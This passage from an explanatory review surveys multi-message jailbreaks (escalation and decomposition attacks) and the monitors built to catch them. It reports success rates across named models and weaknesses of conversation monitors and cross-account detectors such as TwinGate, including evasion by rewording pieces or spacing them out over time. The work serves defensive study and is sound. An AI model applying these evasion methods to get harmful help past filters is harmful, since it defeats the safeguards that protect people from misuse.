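Fomin suggests two ways around this. The customer can pass each prompt through a smaller open model and probe that one, or use a probe to help develop a classifier that needs only the text. The first option requires an extra model run for every prompt, and detection can depend heavily on which model is used. On one held-out set of attacks against AI agents, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9 per cent, while the probe on the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. A small model may also fail to interpret a disguised request that the larger model interprets correctly and answers, and the small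 model's activations would then show no sign of the attack.

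## What happens when the request is spread over several messages?

An attacker who spreads a request over several messages can make each one harmless as well as fluent, so a filter that reads one message at a time may have nothing to detect. Similarly, someone planning a surprise party might ask one friend when the guest of honour finishes work, another whether a hall is free on Friday, and a third for the name of a good baker. None of them can tell from one question that a party is planned. Someone who heard all three questions might guess, but could be wrong, since people ask about halls and bakers for many reasons.

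Monitors that read the whole conversation have caught more than 90 per cent of attacks in several 2026 studies. One such monitor caught only 12 per cent in the August 2026 audit, but the audit had changed how that monitor raises alarms.

### Escalation and decomposition

An *escalating* attack starts on a harmless topic and moves step by step towards the forbidden one. The last message may be openly harmful, but the earlier exchanges make the model more likely to answer it. Meincke and colleagues' commitment prompts were a two-step version, in which the model first complied with a smaller request.

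In a *decomposition* attack, the attacker splits a harmful request into parts that each look harmless and combines the answers afterwards. The attacker can send the parts in separate conversations or from separate accounts, and some of the criminals in Cisco Talos' logs split their work across sessions.

A filter that reads single messages has more trouble detecting a harmful request split over several messages than an ordinary jailbreak prompt. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) split up dangerous questions that safety-trained models refuse, along with questions on similar topics that the models answer. Llama Guard 3 barely distinguished the two sets of pieces, with an AUROC of 0.60. It reached 0.71 on ordinary jailbreak prompts made from the same questions. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised the figures to 0.76 for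 pieces and 0.89 for jailbreaks.

### Cisco's test of 15 proprietary models

In May 2026, Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, compared single-message and multi-message attacks on 15 closed models for the network company Cisco. They used 2,006 single prompts per model and a total of 6,986 multi-message attacks, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's answers. Success rates ranged from 2.2 to 64.9 per cent with one message and from 7.9 to 88.3 per cent with several. The table shows some of the models:

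| Model | One message | Several messages |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

The difference between the two columns doesn't cleanly measure what extra messages add. All three of Amazon's Nova models resisted attacks spread over several messages better than single-message attacks, even though an attacker with several messages could send the single prompt first. The two tests must therefore differ in some other way, such as in the requests they use or how they count attempts. Comparing the two Grok settings is more informative because both were tested with the same evaluation, and turning reasoning on halved the attack success rate.

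The success rate depended far more on the model than on the attacker's strategy. Across the 15 models, the five main strategies succeeded between 20 and 30 per cent of the time, with gradual escalation lowest and role-play highest. Within each strategy, the success rates for the most and least vulnerable models differed by about 80 to 89 percentage points.

Conley and Chang took the success labels from Cisco's evaluation pipeline without rechecking them, and do not say how many came from people and how many from software. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models are vulnerable, which is a reason to check the labels. However, the gaps between models are probably too large for labelling errors to explain.

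The test covered models without added filters. It did not include Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which resisted every combination in FAR.AI's July test. Neither study shows how well those two models resist an attacker who adapts to their answers.

### The audit's conversation monitor

Pratap and colleagues also tested a monitor designed for decomposition attacks. They ran 1,000 four-message attack conversations on each of their six models. The first column below gives their earlier results for single prompts with no defence:

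| Model | One message, attack succeeded | Four messages, attack succeeded | Four messages, monitor raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0% | 75.7% | 12.7% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56% | 59.9% | 17.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 24% | 56.1% | 7.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0% | 34.9% | 17.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 21.0% | 26.8% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0% | 5.0% | 0.6% |
| All six | 13.3% | 42.1% | 13.8% |

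Four models refused all 100 single prompts, but the four-message attacks succeeded against them between 5.0 and 75.7 per cent of the time. A model's responses to single prompts are evidently a poor guide to how it handles a longer conversation.

Of the 6,000 conversations, 2,526 (42.10 per cent) ended in a harmful answer. The monitor flagged 12.11 per cent of those and a slightly higher share, 15.1 per cent, of the conversations labelled clean in the audit, where the attack had failed.

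The 15.1 per cent seems to be the share of failed attacks that the monitor flagged, not the share of harmless conversations, because the audit describes this whole test as decomposition attacks. Flagging a failed attack is hardly a mistake, and the audit's scoring would have counted an alarm as false even if it had stopped an attack in time. But even if every alarm is counted as correct, the monitor flagged only 13.8 per cent of the attacks.

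### Was it a fair test of the original monitor?

The audit's result is weak evidence about the original monitor, which Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues designed. As Pratap and colleagues describe it, the monitor reads the conversation so far after each message, estimates the probability of a harmful aim, and stops the conversation if the estimate passes a threshold. They report a 93 per cent success rate for it on DecomposedHarm, Chen and colleagues' own benchmark.

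Pratap and colleagues say the original work does not specify how to accumulate evidence over a conversation, so they supplied their own alarm rule. It uses the same running sum as CPD Online, but with a harmfulness score for each message instead of entropy. Their description does not make clear how much of the conversation the scorer was given each time. If it scored each message in isolation, the rule was vulnerable to decomposition, because several near-zero scores still add up to almost zero. Scoring the whole conversation after each message avoids this.

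Pratap and colleagues also pooled the results of two scorers. A keyword scorer, which is likely to miss rephrased requests, checked half the records, and a language model checked the other half. If the keyword scorer caught nothing and successful attacks were evenly divided between the halves, the language model would have caught about 24 per cent of the attacks in its half, which is twice the pooled figure but still poor. They say the most important follow-up is to report results for each scorer separately.

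A filter that checks the model's answers could have detected the harm. Llama Guard 3 was the audit's judge, so by construction it would have flagged all 2,526 finished conversations if run as a filter on them. The audit covered only defences that check the user's input, so it left out filters that check answers.

The original design did better in an independent test. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, turned the DecomposedHarm tasks into full conversations between a user and an AI agent that can use tools. One of the original monitor's prompts, run on Gemma 4, caught 94 per cent of the attacks while flagging at most 10 per cent of harmless conversations. So the original 93 per cent result was not specific to one model, though both tests draw on the same tasks. Pratap and colleagues think the individual pieces in DecomposedHarm may be more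 suspicious than those in their own attacks. Running the original prompts on the audit's conversations would test this.

### Monitors that read the whole conversation

*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tested the same detector with and without the user's earlier messages. The detector flags a conversation if any message triggers an alarm. With only the current message, it missed 6.3 per cent of harmful conversations and flagged 51.2 per cent of harmless ones. With all the user's messages so far, it missed 4.2 per cent and flagged 22.0 per cent. Most of the benefit was in fewer false alarms, probably because earlier messages can show that an odd-looking question is innocent. The test was small, and a monitor that interrupts about one in five harmless conversations is still unusable on its own.

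Pramod and colleagues found a larger gain in recall when the monitor read the whole conversation. With false alarms limited to 10 per cent of harmless conversations, it caught 95.6 per cent of decomposition attacks, compared with 78.4 per cent for a monitor that saw only the agent's current message.

They also checked when each monitor raised its first alarm. They counted an alarm as well timed if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and no later than the action that completed the attacker's goal. The monitor with 95.6 per cent recall raised a well-timed alarm in only 16.6 per cent of attacks, and the best monitor did so in 49.5 per cent. Nearly all the badly timed alarms were early, which is less of a problem for a defender who wants to stop an attack, since many came during preparatory steps. In a sample of 21 early alarms, only one came before anything harmful had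 appeared.

Even when the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors instructed to judge its actions flagged 28 to 48 per cent of the conversations on most of the models tested. An operator would therefore spend much of its reviewing time on requests that the agent had already refused.

Purpose-built classifiers report far fewer false alarms. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, describe one from the security company Zscaler. A small language model summarises each message as a list of numbers, and a second network compares the summaries and can look back at individual words. On 14,038 conversations, the results were:

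| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zscaler's classifier | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Same summaries, averaged | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 as judge | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, recent messages only | 36.2% | 3.4% |

Averaging the summaries discards the order of the messages and can hide one suspicious message among many ordinary ones, which may explain the lower recall. The comparison with Claude is less fair because Hu and colleagues trained their classifier on nearly 100,000 labelled conversations, including many of the attack types used in the test, while Claude had no such training. Decompositions, the hardest kind of attack, made up only about 4 per cent of the training attacks, so the overall recall may not apply to them.

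A very different approach is to write explicit rules. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuard*, define 15 facts that a program can check in each exchange, such as whether the user has stated a harmful aim and whether the assistant has given detailed steps. Ten rules combine these facts, and none can raise an alarm unless the assistant has provided something substantive. Six of the rules link neighbouring exchanges and have the form

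alarm if, for some exchange *t*, *H* is true at *t* and *G* is true at *t* + 1

where *H* and *G* are combinations of facts. For example, *H* might require a stated harmful aim, and *G* a request to continue that the assistant fulfils. The system can hold back each answer until it has checked the rules, and an alarm identifies the exchanges that caused it.

On three sets of conversations, SpecGuard's recall was 90.7 to 98.4 per cent, with false-positive rates of 2.8 to 10.7 per cent. Four guard models that classified each exchange separately had recall of 5.6 to 62.7 per cent, with false-positive rates of 0.2 to 7.6 per cent.

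Without the six linking rules, SpecGuard would still have caught about 97, 88 and 80 per cent of the attacks in the three sets, so the figures don't support crediting the whole difference to reading across messages. However, some of the other four rules may use facts carried over from earlier exchanges. The guard models could also have read the full conversation, but Li and colleagues did not test them that way. Rules like these may have little to match when an attacker never states the aim.

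### Linking separate conversations

A monitor that reads one conversation cannot detect an attack spread over several, so the operator has to link the conversations, most easily by account. Brown and colleagues first tried giving a classifier the user's most recent prompts, but attackers could push the suspicious ones out of the classifier's input by adding harmless prompts. Zscaler's classifier could have the same weakness, because it keeps only the 24 most recent messages, including the model's replies.

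Brown and colleagues then kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, however old, and had a language model judge them together. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, AUROC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With their specially trained Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. The gain therefore depended on a model that could reason about the prompts as a group. Mixing in enough harmless prompts still raised false alarms considerably.

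Attackers can also spread their requests over several accounts. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for related requests in a service's entire traffic, without information about who sent them. It uses a small model trained to turn requests that serve the same harmful aim into similar lists of numbers, even when their topics differ. TwinGate blocks a request if its list is close enough to that of an earlier request. To limit false alarms, it lets a request through if an ordinary embedding model shows that the request closely resembles one the system has already allowed.

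TwinGate flagged at least one piece of more than 76 per cent of the attacks and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.2 per cent of harmless requests. In a separate check, when it stopped an attack, it did so at the third piece on average, so the attacker had usually received one or two answers by then. At those rates, a service handling a million harmless requests and 100 attacks would stop about 76 of the attacks and block up to 2,000 harmless requests. The test attacks had different aims from the training attacks, but the same three language models had split up both sets, so pieces written by a person might be harder to link.

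Sun and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how TwinGate worked. A program that generates decomposition attacks succeeded about 99 per cent of the time without a defence and 9 per cent with TwinGate. Rewording each piece raised the success rate against TwinGate to about 16 per cent, and the adaptive attacks reached 18 per cent overall.

An attacker could also leave more time between the pieces. One 40-gigabyte GPU could store about six million requests, and a service receiving 1,000 requests a second would fill that space in 100 minutes. Sun and colleagues extended the system's memory by merging similar requests. The system then lost little accuracy when it had room for only a quarter of the test traffic, even with the pieces of each attack as far apart as possible, but accuracy fell noticeably at 15 per cent. A large service would therefore need far more storage to catch someone who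 spreads the pieces over weeks, and it would have to keep a record of what all its users asked during that time.
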